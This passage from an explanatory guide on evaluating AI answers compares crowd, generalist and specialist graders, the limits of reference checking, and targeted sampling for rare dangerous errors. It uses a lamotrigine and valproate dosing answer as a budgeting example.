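| Clinical advice | Two or three clinicians who treat the condition, with a separate question about missing warnings | Graders with the same general training may all lack the same exception, and physicians agree poorly about risk warnings | Inference, with direct evidence only for diagnosis |
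| Rare errors that could cause serious harm | Several varied first readers, with any single objection going to a specialist, who also reads the riskiest answers that passed | A majority vote discards the one grader who sees the fault | Inference from arithmetic and from tests on language models |

The row on facts applies best to simple verdicts. In *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021), crowdworkers rated statements about COVID-19 that professional fact-checkers at PolitiFact had already rated. The crowd's average rating rose with the experts' rating, but workers barely distinguished "false" statements from "pants on fire" ones, PolitiFact's lowest category. A crowd may therefore be able to tell sound answers from faulty ones but not judge which faults are worst.

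References don't help with every factual error either. Some of the false claims in Zhou and Lin's tests contradicted themselves. The models accepted 1.3 per cent of these claims without references, but 13.8 per cent when they checked every claim against a reference. Graders who look everything up should also have to say whether the answer makes sense on its own.

A random sample of the answers graders agreed on is a poor safeguard against rare errors. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, a specialist who reads 100 at random will find nothing about 90 per cent of the time. She would do better to read the answers most likely to contain a known kind of danger, such as every answer that mentions two interacting drugs. The evaluator can also plant faults among the answers to measure how many the whole process catches.

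Clinical advice is the most uncertain row. Pooled non-specialists beat a single specialist at diagnosing written cases, so a panel of general doctors might also do well at grading advice. But those specialists were only slightly better than individual non-specialists, and a specialist's advantage could be much larger when an answer depends on an exception to a standard dose.

One output can also belong in several rows. In the lamotrigine answer, the starting dose can be looked up, but noticing the missing warning about valproate takes clinical judgment. With $600, the evaluator could pay two nurses a total of $100 to check the dose against the prescribing instructions for a patient on valproate, and two neurologists a total of $400 to look for omissions. The remaining $100 wouldn't pay for enough patients to show whether patients generally find such answers easy to follow, so she should study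 that separately across many answers.
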